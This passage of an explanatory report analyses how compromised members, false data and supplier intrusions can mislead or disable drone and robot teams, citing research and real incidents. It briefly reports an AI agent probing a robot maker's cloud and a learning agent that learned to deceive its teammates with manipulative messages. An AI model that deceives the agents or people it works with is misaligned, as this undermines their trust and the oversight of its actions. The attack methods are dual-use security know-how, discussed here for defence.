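A compromised member might also attack the server. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran an AI agent on a Unitree G1's own computer and had it look for ways into the manufacturer's cloud. The agent mapped the robot's connections, including those that coordinate updates. The servers rejected its attempts to log in anonymously. The team prepared logins using the robot's own certificate but, for ethical reasons, didn't try them, so the experiment doesn't establish that one robot could take over the service.

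A cloud service can connect machines that have no direct link, as it did with Shark's robot vacuums. Each vacuum had its own certificate, but the certificates' permissions were too broad. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that a researcher who uses the name tokay0 took the certificate from one vacuum and used it to control a second through the cloud. Over 24 hours, tokay0 saw about 674,000 vacuums in one cloud region send a reply associated with the command feature. The hands-on test involved only two vacuums, and the company has since fixed the problem on its servers.

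### How much identical software matters

All three routes are more dangerous if the members run the same software, because an attacker can then use the same flaw against all of them. A force could instead use several designs, but whether this makes it safer depends on how many members it can lose and still carry out its mission.

Take a force of forty members that share one design, and suppose that the design has a 10% chance of containing a flaw the attacker can exploit. If it does, the attacker takes all forty. Now suppose the force has four designs, with ten members each, and that each design independently has the same 10% chance. The expected loss is four members in both cases:

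one design: 0.1 × 40 = 4

four designs: 4 × (0.1 × 10) = 4

If each design has an independent 10% chance of containing a flaw, using four designs instead of one cuts the risk of losing the whole fleet from 10% to 0.1⁴, or 0.01%, because the attacker needs a flaw in every design. But it also raises the chance that at least one design has a flaw from 10% to 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

| Members lost | One design | Four independent designs |
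|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 65.61% |
| At least 10 | 10% | 34.39% |
| At least 20 | 10% | 5.23% |
| At least 30 | 10% | 0.37% |
| All 40 | 10% | 0.01% |

Using several designs helps a force that can spare many members, but increases the risk for one that needs nearly all of them. If a search can continue with half its members, the force is much better off with four designs than with one. If a mission fails as soon as ten members are lost, a single design is safer, because the chance of failure is 10%, compared with 34% for four designs.

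#### Why the designs aren't independent

The 0.01% figure depends on the designs failing independently, but real designs often share code, suppliers or design habits. *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute INCIBE, notes that Unitree derives the firmware for all its models from one codebase. A buyer who mixed Unitree's robot dogs with its humanoids would have the same Bluetooth flaw in both.

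Products from different makers can also share a weakness through a common standard. Two unrelated drones may both accept forged orders if their makers keep MAVLink's unauthenticated default, which INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1579* (2026) records. Aleks's audit is more troubling for anyone who relies on a variety of products for protection, because it found that six independent projects all made the same mistake about trusting the vehicle.

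Even a small shared risk removes much of the protection that four designs give against total loss. Suppose that each design still has a 10% chance of a flaw, but this now includes a 1% chance of a flaw in a component that all four use. The chance of losing all forty machines rises from 0.01% to about 1%. The chance of losing at least ten stays high, at about 32%, so the force keeps nearly all the extra exposure that came with using four designs.

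A shared control station has a similar effect. If any compromised member could take over the station, a flaw in one of the four designs would let an attacker reach all forty members. The chance of total loss would then be 34%, compared with 10% for a single design. In this example, four designs reduce the chance of total loss only if the chance that the station falls to a compromised member is below about 29%. A force that buys several kinds of drone should therefore secure the station first.

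#### What variety costs

Each additional design needs its own testing, spare parts, training and security updates. The updates alone can take a lot of work. GCVE's *PX4 Autopilot through 1.17.0 Stack Exhaustion via tests file2 Command* (2026) describes a flaw that can crash the flight controller, but only someone who already has command access to the drone can exploit it. The operator still has to read such notices to find the ones that matter. An operator with four autopilots has four sets of notices to follow, and a missed update exposes a quarter of the force.

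Different machines can also work together only by sharing one protocol or using middleware to translate between several, and either choice adds a component they all depend on. MAVROS makes this kind of connection, and it is one of the projects in which Aleks found the trust fault.

Using more designs gives the attacker more software to search for flaws, but this deters attackers less now that AI can do much of the searching. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes a test by the AI company Anthropic in which its Claude models, given a codebase and no hints, found 11 of 21 known past bugs.

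Giving each machine its own keys is usually cheaper than giving it different software, but separate keys don't remove a flaw that all the machines share. The operator also has to restrict what each key permits and protect the service that issues the keys. Shark's individual certificates allowed too much, and Unitree's cloud gave robots' keys to strangers.

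## How can one lying member mislead a team whose other members are sound?

An attacker who controls one member can mislead the others without infecting them. The compromised member can stay in the group and send false data, which leads the other members' software to make wrong decisions even though it is working as designed. How much the attacker gains depends on how the other members combine the data they receive.

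### Averaging with a member that never gives way

The simplest way to agree on a value is to take an average. Suppose five robots have to choose a meeting point on a line, and each can hear all the others. Four are honest and start at 10, 11, 12 and 13 metres. The fifth is compromised and always reports 100 metres, wherever it really is. In every round, the honest robots move to the mean of all five reported positions.

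The first mean is (10 + 11 + 12 + 13 + 100) / 5 = 29.2, so all four honest robots move to 29.2. The second is (4 × 29.2 + 100) / 5 = 43.36. The gap between the honest robots' mean position and 100 starts at 88.5 metres and shrinks by a fifth each round:

gap after k rounds = 88.5 × 0.8ᵏ

| Rounds | Honest robots' mean position (m) | Gap to 100 (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.5 | 88.5 |
| 1 | 29.2 | 70.8 |
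| 2 | 43.36 | 56.64 |
| 5 | 71.0 | 29.0 |
| 10 | 90.5 | 9.5 |
| 20 | 98.98 | 1.02 |

If the fifth robot had been honest and had started at 14, all five would have met at 12 after one round. Averaging works when every robot moves toward the others, but here the fifth keeps reporting 100 and only the honest robots move. While they are short of 100, the mean of the five reports is closer to 100 than they are, so they move again, and they can settle only at 100. Their starting positions affect how long this takes but not where it ends, so the attacker can pick any meeting point by having the fifth robot report it every round.

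Adding honest robots only slows the process. With 99 of them starting around the same place, the gap shrinks by 1% a round, and they come within a metre of 100 after about 450 rounds. If the group exchanges positions ten times a second, that takes about 45 seconds.

The liar can mislead even honest robots that don't hear it directly. Suppose each honest robot averages only with its neighbours, over two-way links. The group can't settle while any robot is short of 100. The robot at the lowest position would stay there only if all its neighbours were at the same position, and the same would have to be true of their neighbours, and so on along the links. One of those chains leads to the liar, which reports 100, so some robot on it must still move.

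A constant report of 100 is easy to notice, but the liar can instead always report a position one metre beyond the honest robots' current one. The honest robots then move 20 centimetres each round and drift 20 metres in 100 rounds, without ever receiving a number that looks strange. In this five-robot group, a filter that discards the most extreme reports before averaging stops both versions.

With several compromised members, the group may fail to agree at all. Lee and Min's *Distributed Control of Multi-Robot Systems* describes eight robots that normally gather at a common point. When four of them had corrupted sensor readings, the group didn't come together.

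### One machine posing as several

In a Sybil attack, a compromised member can gain more influence by inventing other members and sending messages in their names. If the fifth robot in the example poses as four robots that all report 100, the first mean is (46 + 400) / 8 = 55.75 instead of 29.2. The honest robots come within a metre of 100 after 7 rounds instead of 21.

In plain averaging, false identities only make the attack faster, because one liar can already mislead the team. They matter more in voting. Suppose five members vote on whether to continue or turn back, and the four honest ones vote to continue. The liar loses four to one, but if it invents four more members, it wins five to four. In an auction for tasks, invented bidders can win several tasks, which nobody then carries out. False identities can also defeat a defence designed for at most F compromised members, because a single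 machine can pose as more than F.

If all members share one signing key, a compromised member can send messages under any identity, real or invented. Giving each member its own key before the mission limits the attacker to identities whose keys it holds. However, an enemy that has captured several drones can store all their keys on one machine and use it to send messages under each drone's identity. The limit is also harder to enforce in a group that accepts new machines during a mission, because an existing member or server has to authenticate each one.

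An invented member can also report a position, and other drones that rely on reported positions to avoid collisions will steer around a machine that doesn't exist.

### False positions and collision avoidance

Drones in a group keep apart by steering away from whatever is close. An attacker who controls what seems to be close therefore has some control over where they go.

The first large set of tests used intruding drones instead of false messages. *SWARMFLAWFINDER* (Jung, Ahad and colleagues, 2022) tested four published algorithms for navigation, search and rescue by flying simulated attack drones near groups of 4 to 15 members. The attack drones avoided direct crashes and had no access to the group's software. A mission counted as failed if a member hit an obstacle or another member, or if the mission took about twice as long as usual. Testing each algorithm for 24 hours produced 4,684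 failed runs, which were reduced to 42 distinct failures with 15 root causes. The algorithms' developers confirmed all 42. The number of failed runs doesn't indicate how often a real attacker would succeed, because the testing tool deliberately searched for failures.

In one failure, four drones were carrying an object on strings, each steering by the sum of a pull towards the destination and a push away from anything nearby. An attack drone flew between two of them as an obstacle approached, and the combined pushes sent the leader into the obstacle. When the attack was repeated with real drones in a laboratory, the whole group crashed. The other failures come from simulation.

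Another algorithm assigned search tasks to drones by bidding. It didn't exclude crashed drones, so it could assign a task to one and wait indefinitely. It also gave working drones too much time to finish. The long deadline would help a compromised member that wins tasks with false bids, although Jung and colleagues didn't test that.

Such algorithms can be repaired, but the fixes can conflict. Jung and colleagues report in an appendix that applying all the fixes to the navigation algorithm cut failed runs from 1,554 to 104. The remaining failures arose because one fix made the drones wait for stragglers while another made them avoid obstacles more actively, and this conflict sometimes left the group stuck. After adjusting the settings, the researchers found no failures in another 24 hours of testing. *RSFuzz* (2024) continued this work with a search guided by a measure of how well the group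 follows its rules of behaviour.

In all these tests, a machine really flew past the group, but a false position can have a similar effect without one. Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2023) introduced SwarmFuzz, a tool that searches for ways to cause a crash by falsifying one drone's satellite position. It succeeded in an average of 48.8% of simulated missions under the Vicsek algorithm, which flies a group to a destination in formation. It found no way to cause a crash under the Olfati-Saber algorithm, which they used to explore an area full of obstacles. The table shows results for a more general tool that Yao and colleagues added in 2026, as the share of missions, out of 100 for each combination, in which a false position made another drone crash or get stuck.

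| Drones in the group | Vicsek, 5 m error | Vicsek, 10 m error | Olfati-Saber, 5 m error | Olfati-Saber, 10 m error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28% | 49% | 61% | 75% |
| 10 | 42% | 65% | 87% | 99% |
| 15 | 83% | 94% | 97% | 100% |

Larger groups did worse because they were more crowded, which left less room for error. Extra honest members at least delay the attacker in the averaging example, but here they give the attacker more drones to crash.

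The errors were also too small for most single-drone spoofing detectors, which ignore errors below ten metres because ordinary satellite navigation can be that far off. Every neighbour received the same wrong position, so a defence that looks for Byzantine members by comparing what each neighbour heard would find no discrepancy.

Timing would make these rates hard to match outdoors. If the false position lasts slightly too long or ends too soon, the neighbour passes safely on one side of the obstacle or the other. The tool could repeat the same simulated mission until it found the right duration. A real attacker may get only one attempt, in wind that the simulation did not include.

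*Automated Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Multi-Robot Navigation Systems* comes closer to the case of a lying member. Its tool, Raven, feeds false data to two collision-avoidance methods, ORCA and GLAS, and can keep that data within the range of normal sensor noise. A single false item was enough to push robots off course or make them collide. The tests used two simulators and physical Crazyflies, which are small research drones.

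### False sensor reports

Members also share what their sensors detect, and a lying member can send false data. Most research on this problem concerns road vehicles, which can share data from lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, so that one car can detect what is hidden from another. Military machines that pool their sensor data would face the same problem.

Vehicles can share raw scans, data that a neural network has partly processed, or lists of detected objects. In *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) attacked all three kinds of sharing. They used 300 simulated traffic scenes to test adding a false object and 300 to test hiding a real one. Each scene had three to five connected vehicles, including one attacker.

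| What the vehicles share | Attacker added a false object | Attacker hid a real object |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scans | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Partly processed data | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Lists of detected objects | 98.7% | 0.3% |

The last row shows a large difference between adding false objects and hiding real ones, because a car that combines several lists keeps an object if any one vehicle reports it. A false entry therefore stays in, but leaving out a real object has no effect if an honest vehicle can see it. When vehicles share raw or partly processed data instead, the car draws a single conclusion from everything it receives, and false data can outweigh what the honest vehicles saw. The figures for added objects somewhat overstate the attack's success, because the researchers counted any overlap between the detected object and the intended place as a success.

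The researchers also recorded data from three real cars at Mcity, a mock town for vehicle testing, and ran the attacks on the recordings. In one case Apollo, the driving software made by Baidu, stopped for a car that didn't exist. In another it reported a collision with a car that the attack had hidden. Nobody drove a car under attack, so the tests show that the method works on real sensor data but don't show how a moving vehicle would respond.

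#### Smaller lies

A fake object is conspicuous if an honest vehicle has a clear view of the spot. Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, tried a less noticeable attack that shifts the apparent position of a real car by at most half a metre in each scan. The receiving car's software magnifies the error as it tracks the other car and predicts its path. A shift of half a metre grew to about 1.4 metres in the tracking and to an average of 3 to 5 metres in the predicted path. A car keeping to its own lane can then seem about to change lanes.

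Researchers tested the attack's effects in a driving simulator. The attacked car braked for no reason on nine of 12 clear roads, and the attack slowed it by an average of 11.7 kilometres per hour. In ten other runs, a stopped vehicle partly blocked the lane, and the attacker made it seem to be out of the way. In four of these runs, the car braked late, with less than 1.5 seconds left before a collision instead of 2.6.

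In simulated datasets, the attack made the software predict that another car would come within three metres in 19% to 50% of cases, depending on the setup, compared with 7% to 11% in data recorded from real vehicles. The simulated results may therefore exaggerate the danger on real roads. But the detector from the 2023 work, which compares what different vehicles see, caught only 5% to 13% of the small shifts at a setting that also raised false alarms in 5% of normal cases.

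The attacker in these tests had a copy of the perception model, which is realistic if all members run the same one. But using different models may not help. In a simulation, Zhang and colleagues prepared the attack on one model and used it against a vehicle running another. It succeeded in 87.5% of cases, compared with 73.3% against a vehicle running the same model. The vehicles had to convert their data into a common form to share it, and the conversion preserved the false position.

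### Messages that neural networks write

The partly processed data in these experiments is an example of learned communication. A neural network turns what a member senses into a long list of numbers, which the other members' networks have learned to interpret. No engineer decided what each number means, so a person can't tell that a message is false by reading it.

*Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) is an early study of this weakness. In one simulated task, members viewed a set of objects from two to seven viewpoints, as a group of drones might. In another, up to seven vehicles shared lidar data. The attacker changed each number in its message by no more than a small fixed amount. The altered message looked normal but severely reduced the receivers' ability to detect objects.

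In the viewpoint task, a single attacker had less effect as the number of honest members grew, because each receiver averaged the messages. Changing one of N messages by ε moved the average by only ε/N. The robots choosing a meeting point don't get this protection because they average repeatedly. With 99 honest robots, one liar moves the group less than a metre in a single round, but each round adds to the damage of the last. A group that averages once and then acts is therefore much harder for one liar to mislead than a group that keeps averaging until everyone agrees.

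Dilution also depends on the limit that Tu and colleagues placed on the attacker. In the 2026 vehicle tests, the attacker amplified its false data to outweigh the honest vehicles' data, and increasing the number of honest vehicles from one to three reduced the attack's effect only slightly. However, amplifying the data leaves a trace that a detector can look for.

Learned messages would be hard for an outsider to forge, because two networks trained for the same task can represent the same input in completely different ways. Tu and colleagues found that an attack prepared on one network was almost useless against another. It worked much better after the attacker intercepted genuine messages and trained a substitute network to imitate them. A compromised member already has a working copy of the network and receives the others' messages, so it doesn't need to intercept messages or train a substitute.

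When Zhang and colleagues reproduced this first attack for their 2023 study, it created an average of 56 false objects per scan, many of them off the road or facing the wrong way. It produced the intended error at the chosen place in only 14% to 22% of cases, and their detector caught it every time. The later attacks replaced this widespread disruption with control over a single object.

A member may also learn to mislead others without being programmed to lie. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) trained simulated agents to cooperate on a grid, where they had to cover an area or find paths to their goals. The agents learned both how to move and what to tell one another. The researchers then replaced one agent with one rewarded only for its own results, and kept the rest of the team unchanged while the new agent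 learned.

The selfish agent learned to send messages that manipulated the others, and it did significantly better than the cooperative team. Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a separate network to translate each message back into what the sender had supposedly observed. The deception appeared when agents competed for limited rewards or for the same space, so the experiment isn't evidence that a team with a shared goal will start lying by itself. However, it does suggest that an attacker who can retrain one member may not need to understand the group's learned messages, because the attacker could reward that member for the outcome they want and let it discover which messages produce it.

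## What has happened outside the laboratory?

Attackers have watched video from military drones, infected computers that support them, drawn aircraft off course and broken into the companies that supply them. No public case shows an attacker compromising one member of a networked autonomous force and using it to mislead or infect the others.

The table grades the main cases by how far the attacker got and who reported it. A victim's admission is usually better evidence than an attacker's claim, because victims rarely invent their own failures, though they have reason to understate them.

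| Case | What the attacker reached | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Predator video, 2008–09 | Data | US officials |
| Creech air base virus, 2011 | Computers supporting the control stations | US Air Force |
| Capture of an RQ-170, 2011 | Command link and satellite navigation, if Iran's account is true | Iran; US officials blamed a malfunction |
| Russian "1001" firmware, 2025 | Supplier, and messages on operators' terminals | The firmware's developers |
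| Ukrainian drones on allied soil, 2026 | Navigation of individual drones | Lithuania |
| Quantum Systems, 2026 | Supplier, and reportedly customers' servers | The company for the first, press reports for the second |

### The attack on Quantum Systems

Quantum Systems, a Bavarian company, makes reconnaissance drones for the German, Spanish and Dutch armed forces and for Ukraine. Its customers use a program called QBase on the ground to plan missions, control flights and process what the drones record, so QBase is part of the control station. The German armed forces, the Bundeswehr, fly the company's Vector drone under the name Falke.

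The attackers got into the company's network and put a malicious file, disguised as a genuine update, on the server that distributes QBase updates. The company announced the attack on 12 November 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Хакеры посадили немецкие военные дроны на землю*, notes that the company didn't explain in its announcement how the attackers got in or what the malware could do. B.T.'s *Tysk droneproducent udsat for cyberangreb fra fjendtlig aktør* (2026), a news agency story, dates the attack to late October, while Anadolu Ajansı's *Alman İHA üreticisi Quantum Systems'e siber saldırı* says the company detected it then. If late October is only when the company detected the attack, the attackers may have been in the network for longer.

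#### How far the file travelled

The accounts agree that the file reached the update server, but they differ in how much they report after that. 24 Канал's *Німецький виробник дронів для ЗСУ зазнав кібератаки* (2026), which relies on the Financial Times, and Anadolu Ajansı, which relies on Der Spiegel's security sources, don't mention any spread beyond that server. Коммерсантъ's *Хакеры взломали производителя дронов для Бундесвера и ВСУ Quantum Systems* (2026) cites both the Financial Times and Der Spiegel and says the file spread to servers belonging to the Bundeswehr and other customers, where a check exposed it. The shorter accounts don't contradict this, since they may have left it out.

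WinFuture's *Cyberangriff auf Quantum Systems* (2026) also reports that the file reached customers' servers, and adds that it never reached the drones because the check detected it first. Antipov is more cautious, writing that nobody has confirmed an infection on board a drone and that the number of customers who installed the file is unknown. Antipov's account fits the public evidence better. A file on a customer's server can't affect a control station until someone installs it, and no account establishes whether anyone did.

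No one has shown that the attack infected drones in flight, and Udinmwen's headline for TechRadar describes it as having failed. But the attackers may have wanted flight plans, which would reveal where an army is looking. Malware in a mission-planning program could copy those plans without reaching a drone.

#### The grounding and the investigation

The Bundeswehr stopped flying all of the company's drones as a precaution. According to WinFuture, the company missed a recent military exercise as a result. On 13 November the company told Reuters that the drones were flying again and that no other customer had suspended them, Antipov reports. If the grounding began when the company found the attack, it lasted about two weeks.

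So the attackers made a whole fleet unavailable without, on present evidence, reaching any of its members. The Bundeswehr had little choice, because it couldn't know which machines were safe until someone had examined the file. An attacker could exploit this caution by planting malware whose only purpose is to be found.

B.T. reports that the company said there was no risk in operating its systems. WinFuture and Коммерсантъ report it as saying that no risk remains, which leaves open whether users were at risk before the company contained the attack. Antipov found no published technical description that would let other customers search their own computers for the malware, so they depend on the company's assurance. These customers include civilian surveyors, who use a version of QBase with the company's Trinity Pro drone, although nobody has reported an infection among them.

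Nobody has publicly identified the attackers. Quantum Systems blames "hostile actors" and believes its defence work made it a target. WinFuture reports that Germany's military counter-intelligence service, domestic intelligence agency and federal cybersecurity office are involved. dpa-AFX's *Generalstaatsanwalt ermittelt nach Cyberattacke auf Drohnenfirma Quantum* (2026) reports that the prosecutor general in Bamberg has opened an investigation against persons unknown. The domestic intelligence agency had warned in July that defence companies supporting Ukraine faced a higher risk of sabotage and spying, and Quantum Systems has more than 200 employees in Ukraine. This makes Russia an obvious suspect, but it isn't evidence of who carried out the attack.

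### Other attacks on suppliers

Russian forces had a similar experience in July 2025. Many of them fly Chinese consumer drones with replacement software called "1001", which removes the manufacturer's restrictions and adapts the drones for war. Its developers distribute it through terminals connected to their servers. They announced that unknown attackers had broken into those servers and made the terminals display false messages. They told operators to disconnect the terminals but said the drones remained safe.

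The developers had good reason to reassure soldiers who depended on the software, and no outsider has published an examination of it. Their account does establish that the attackers reached the distribution system and could show messages to operators. To change the software on the drones, the attackers would have had to alter the firmware and get operators to install it, and the developers deny that this happened.

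In the same month, pro-Ukrainian hackers said they had broken into the Russian drone maker Gaskar, taken 47 terabytes of data and destroyed what was on its servers. The figure comes from the attackers' side, and the reported attack was on a factory's computers, not on drones in service.

Attackers also use deception. 24 Канал relays a report that a group called GhostShell has posed as a maker of interceptor drones since February 2026 to get into Ukrainian defence and procurement networks. This case and the takeover of CubePilot's infrastructure in July 2026 suggest that suppliers are now a regular target. Suppliers make sense as targets because their servers are connected to the internet all day, while a military drone may switch on its radio for only a few minutes near the front.

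A captured drone can also carry malware. Forbes reported in April 2025 that Ukraine had begun putting malware on its own drones to harm Russians who captured and reused them. The malware reportedly could damage a USB port, block attempts to reprogram the drone and let Ukrainians take control of it later. The evidence is weak because it came from a video on Russian social media. If the report is true, Ukraine has already used drones to attack the equipment of people who examine them, much as a compromised member might attack its control station.

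### Video and control stations

The oldest well-documented case required little skill. In December 2009, the Wall Street Journal reported that militants in Iraq had recorded live video from US Predator drones with SkyGrabber, a $26 program made for downloading satellite broadcasts. American forces had found the recordings on a captured militant's laptop a year before the article. The program worked because the drones sent the video unencrypted. US officials found no evidence that the militants had taken control of a drone or interfered with its flight.

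Officials had known about the weakness since the war in Bosnia in the 1990s, but had assumed that local enemies wouldn't know how to exploit it. Repairs were slow. Wired reported in 2012 that only 30% to 50% of Predators and their larger successors, Reapers, were using fully encrypted transmissions. States had also been intercepting drone video, with more equipment. In 2016, The Intercept published documents from Edward Snowden showing that British and American intelligence services had used a base in Cyprus to watch video from Israeli drones.

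A second American case came closer to the aircraft's controls. Wired reported in October 2011 that a virus had infected computers at Creech air base in Nevada, from which crews fly Predator and Reaper drones over other countries. Its sources said the virus recorded every key the pilots pressed. The Air Force replied that it had detected the malware on 15 September, that the malware was a common program for stealing passwords, and that it had turned up on portable drives used to move data between systems.

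The Air Force said the infected computers supported the control stations but were separate from the system that pilots use to fly, and that crews stayed in control throughout. Wired's sources and the Air Force disagreed about what the malware did and where it was, but agreed that missions continued. People carried the malware onto military machines that had no internet connection, but the case doesn't show anyone using a control station to attack a drone.

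### Aircraft led astray

In December 2011, Iran displayed a nearly intact American RQ-170, a stealthy reconnaissance drone. An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that Iranian specialists had jammed the drone's command link, which made it fall back on its autopilot. He said they then sent false satellite signals so that it landed in Iran while its navigation system placed it at its base in Afghanistan. US officials blamed the drone's loss on a malfunction.

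Each step in the engineer's account is possible in principle, and a drone that has lost its link is easier to spoof because no operator can correct it. But Iran has not released recordings or flight data that would let outsiders check the story. The aircraft's condition doesn't show whether the story is true, since a drone might also come down fairly intact after a fault. A few months later, Texas researchers found that controlling a drone precisely with false signals is much harder than making it crash, which counts against the claim that the aircraft was made to land at a chosen place.

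During the war in Ukraine, the Ukrainian air force reported that Russia launched 188 drones on the night of 25–26 November 2024. It said it shot down 76, lost track of 95 more after electronic countermeasures, and saw five fly towards Belarus. Spoofing is one of Ukraine's defences, so some of these drones probably navigated by false position signals. However, the air force's count doesn't separate drones that somebody steered from those that lost their way or crashed.

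Lithuania reported in 2026 that Russian interference had steered Ukrainian drones onto allied territory. As a border state, Lithuania is well placed to measure interference and inspect wreckage, so its account is stronger evidence than a claim from either side in the war. But investigators can't infer intent from where a drone comes down alone, because it may drift across a border when jamming leaves it without a position or when spoofing gives it a false one. They could tell the two apart from the drone's log, which would show missing positions if the drone was jammed or a smooth series of wrong ones if it was spoofed.

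Of the recorded cases in the field, these come closest to an attack on many drones at once, but the interference reached each drone directly rather than through a compromised member.

### When the network fails

Accidental outages show how much a force depends on a network. On 24 July 2025, SpaceX's Starlink satellite service failed worldwide for about two and a half hours, which SpaceX blamed on a fault in its internal software. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, reported that the service was down along the entire front, where units use it to relay video and coordinate strikes.

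Another Starlink outage, in August 2025, interrupted a US Navy test off California. Reuters later reported that it left about two dozen uncrewed boats floating without a connection for almost an hour. In a war zone, an hour adrift would give an enemy time to sink or capture the boats, and a captured boat might carry working keys.

The owner of a network can also refuse to provide it. In September 2022, Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet in Crimea with explosive boats guided through Starlink. Elon Musk, who controls Starlink's operator, SpaceX, said he declined an emergency request to activate the service there. His biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had switched off existing coverage, but later corrected this. In February 2026, SpaceX limited service in Ukraine to registered terminals, which cut off Russian units that had been using Starlink without permission, including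 on drones.

A deliberate attack on such a network took place on 24 February 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Hackers broke into the management system of KA-SAT, a satellite internet service run by the American company Viasat. They sent ordinary management commands to tens of thousands of modems at once, overwriting part of their memory so that they could no longer connect. The United States, Britain and the European Union attributed the attack to Russia. In Germany, about 5,800 wind turbines lost their remote monitoring but kept generating power on their own.

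The KA-SAT attack is the best real precedent for one intrusion disabling a whole fleet of devices. The modems obeyed the management system, as they were designed to. No similar attack on a military drone fleet is publicly known, but a fleet that accepts orders or updates from one server has the same structure. The turbines fared better than a group of drones might, because a turbine that loses its connection can stay where it is and keep running.

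### What government testers found

Known incidents include only attacks that were attempted and noticed. Tests are a useful second source because testers know which attacks they attempted. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the Pentagon's tests in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018). It found that between 2012 and 2017 testers routinely discovered serious weaknesses in nearly all the weapon systems under development that they examined.

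In one case, two testers needed an hour to get into a system and a day to take full control of it. In another, a team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. One team watched operators' screens and displayed a message telling the operators to insert two quarters to continue. The testers often used simple tools, and the auditors warned that the tests didn't cover everything a skilled enemy might try.

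The operators' reactions during tests matter just as much for judging how complete the public record is. When one team kept restarting a system, the operators didn't suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal. Another system's alarm detected the intruders, but nobody acted on it because it was always red. Crews who miss attacks in tests may also miss them in war, and those attacks would never enter the record.

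The review is limited evidence about networked autonomous forces. It covers many kinds of weapons without naming the systems, so readers can't tell how many were drones, and the testing it describes ended in 2017. The Pentagon has since tightened its requirements, but new requirements don't by themselves fix equipment already in service. One programme in the review had fixed only one of 20 weaknesses found in an earlier assessment.

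The Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, still assesses whether new weapons can withstand cyberattack. It keeps detailed cyber results in classified reports, and its 2021 annual report also had a restricted edition with material omitted from the public one. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, roughly half its previous size. A smaller staff will probably find fewer weaknesses, so a drop in the number reported would not necessarily mean that weapons had become more secure.

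#### The Army's new command network

One internal document that did become public concerns the kind of network that would carry orders to uncrewed machines. The US Army is building Next Generation Command and Control to connect commanders, soldiers, vehicles and sensors. The defence company Anduril leads work on a prototype, with Palantir and Microsoft among its partners. In the document, a September 2025 memo, the Army's chief technology officer, Gabriele Chiulli, rated the prototype "very high risk".

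The memo said the Army could not control who saw what, track what users did or verify that the software was secure. Any authorised user could reach all the applications and data, whatever their clearance. One application had 25 serious weaknesses in its code, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed assessment. An attacker with one soldier's login could have seen far more than that soldier needed, and the intrusion would have been hard to trace without records of user activity.

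After the press published the memo in October, the Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, replied that the review had worked as intended, helping the service find and reduce the weaknesses. Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot. Both replies are plausible, because prototypes are tested to find faults early. But they come from the people responsible for the system, and outsiders have no later test to compare with the memo. Nobody has reported an enemy exploiting the weaknesses listed in the memo.

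### Why no public case shows one member turning a team

Secrecy explains some of the silence. Attackers who can compromise a member have reason to hide it, because the victim would change its keys and software as soon as it found out. Victims also don't want to reveal a weakness. B.T. reports that when the Financial Times asked about the Quantum Systems attack, the German defence ministry said that, for security reasons, it could not discuss the readiness or use of its equipment.

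Secrets of this kind tend to come out, though. Wired published its story about Creech three weeks after the Air Force detected the virus. The Predator recordings stayed out of the press for about a year, and the attack on Quantum Systems for a few weeks. Many people at the companies or bases involved knew about these incidents. An attack on three drones over a front line might leave no witnesses except a crew that saw them crash, and the crew might blame jamming. Simulations by Yao and colleagues suggest that the drone with the false position may not be among those that crash, which would make the attack even harder to recognize.

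Attackers have also had few teams to target, whatever their weaknesses. In 2025, Ukrainian missions in which drones coordinated their strikes typically used three drones, and most military drones still have a single operator or follow a fixed route.

The attack is also difficult, and often not worth the effort. The attacker has to compromise a working drone or extract its keys, then get back onto the network before the force cancels the keys. A strike mission may be over within minutes. Against three cheap drones, jamming or a shotgun achieves much the same result. An attacker who wants to reach many machines can do so with less risk through a supplier, and can prepare for months beforehand.

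A simple calculation shows how little the absence of cases proves. Let n be the number of missions flown by coordinated teams, p the chance that an attacker turns the team on any one of them, and r the chance that such an attack becomes public. If no case has appeared, the largest value of p that fits the record with 95% confidence is about

p = 3 / (n × r)

If there have been 10,000 such missions and every successful attack became public, p would be at most 0.03%. If only one in a hundred became public, p could be as high as 3%, or 300 turned teams that nobody has heard about. Even that upper limit applies only to how often attackers have succeeded so far. They may hardly have tried, so we can't use it to estimate how often they would succeed if they did.

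The lack of public reports is probably due more to attackers having had few true teams to target than to secrecy. Such attacks are also difficult, but how much that deters attackers depends on what they stand to gain. A group of forty drones that shares one set of keys would justify far more effort than a group of three, so the record from small teams is a poor guide to what attackers will do against large ones.

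## How many compromised members can a team withstand?

The number of compromised members a team can withstand depends on its size, the links between its members, and how freely the compromised members can lie. If every member hears every other, messages are unsigned, and compromised members can tell different neighbours different things, the team needs at least 3F + 1 members to withstand F compromised ones. A team of ten can then withstand three. If a compromised member can only broadcast the same message to all its neighbours, 2F + 1 members can be enough, so a team of ten may withstand four. In most teams, not every member hears every other, so it also matters which members are connected.

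### The Byzantine generals

Some decisions have no halfway point, such as whether to attack or turn back. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, pictured such a decision as an order that a commanding general sends by messenger to several lieutenants. Any of them may be a traitor, including the commander. A procedure for handling the order has to meet two conditions:

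- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, they obey the order the commander sent.

In a group of drones, each member takes the commander's part in turn when it reports a vote or a position to the rest.

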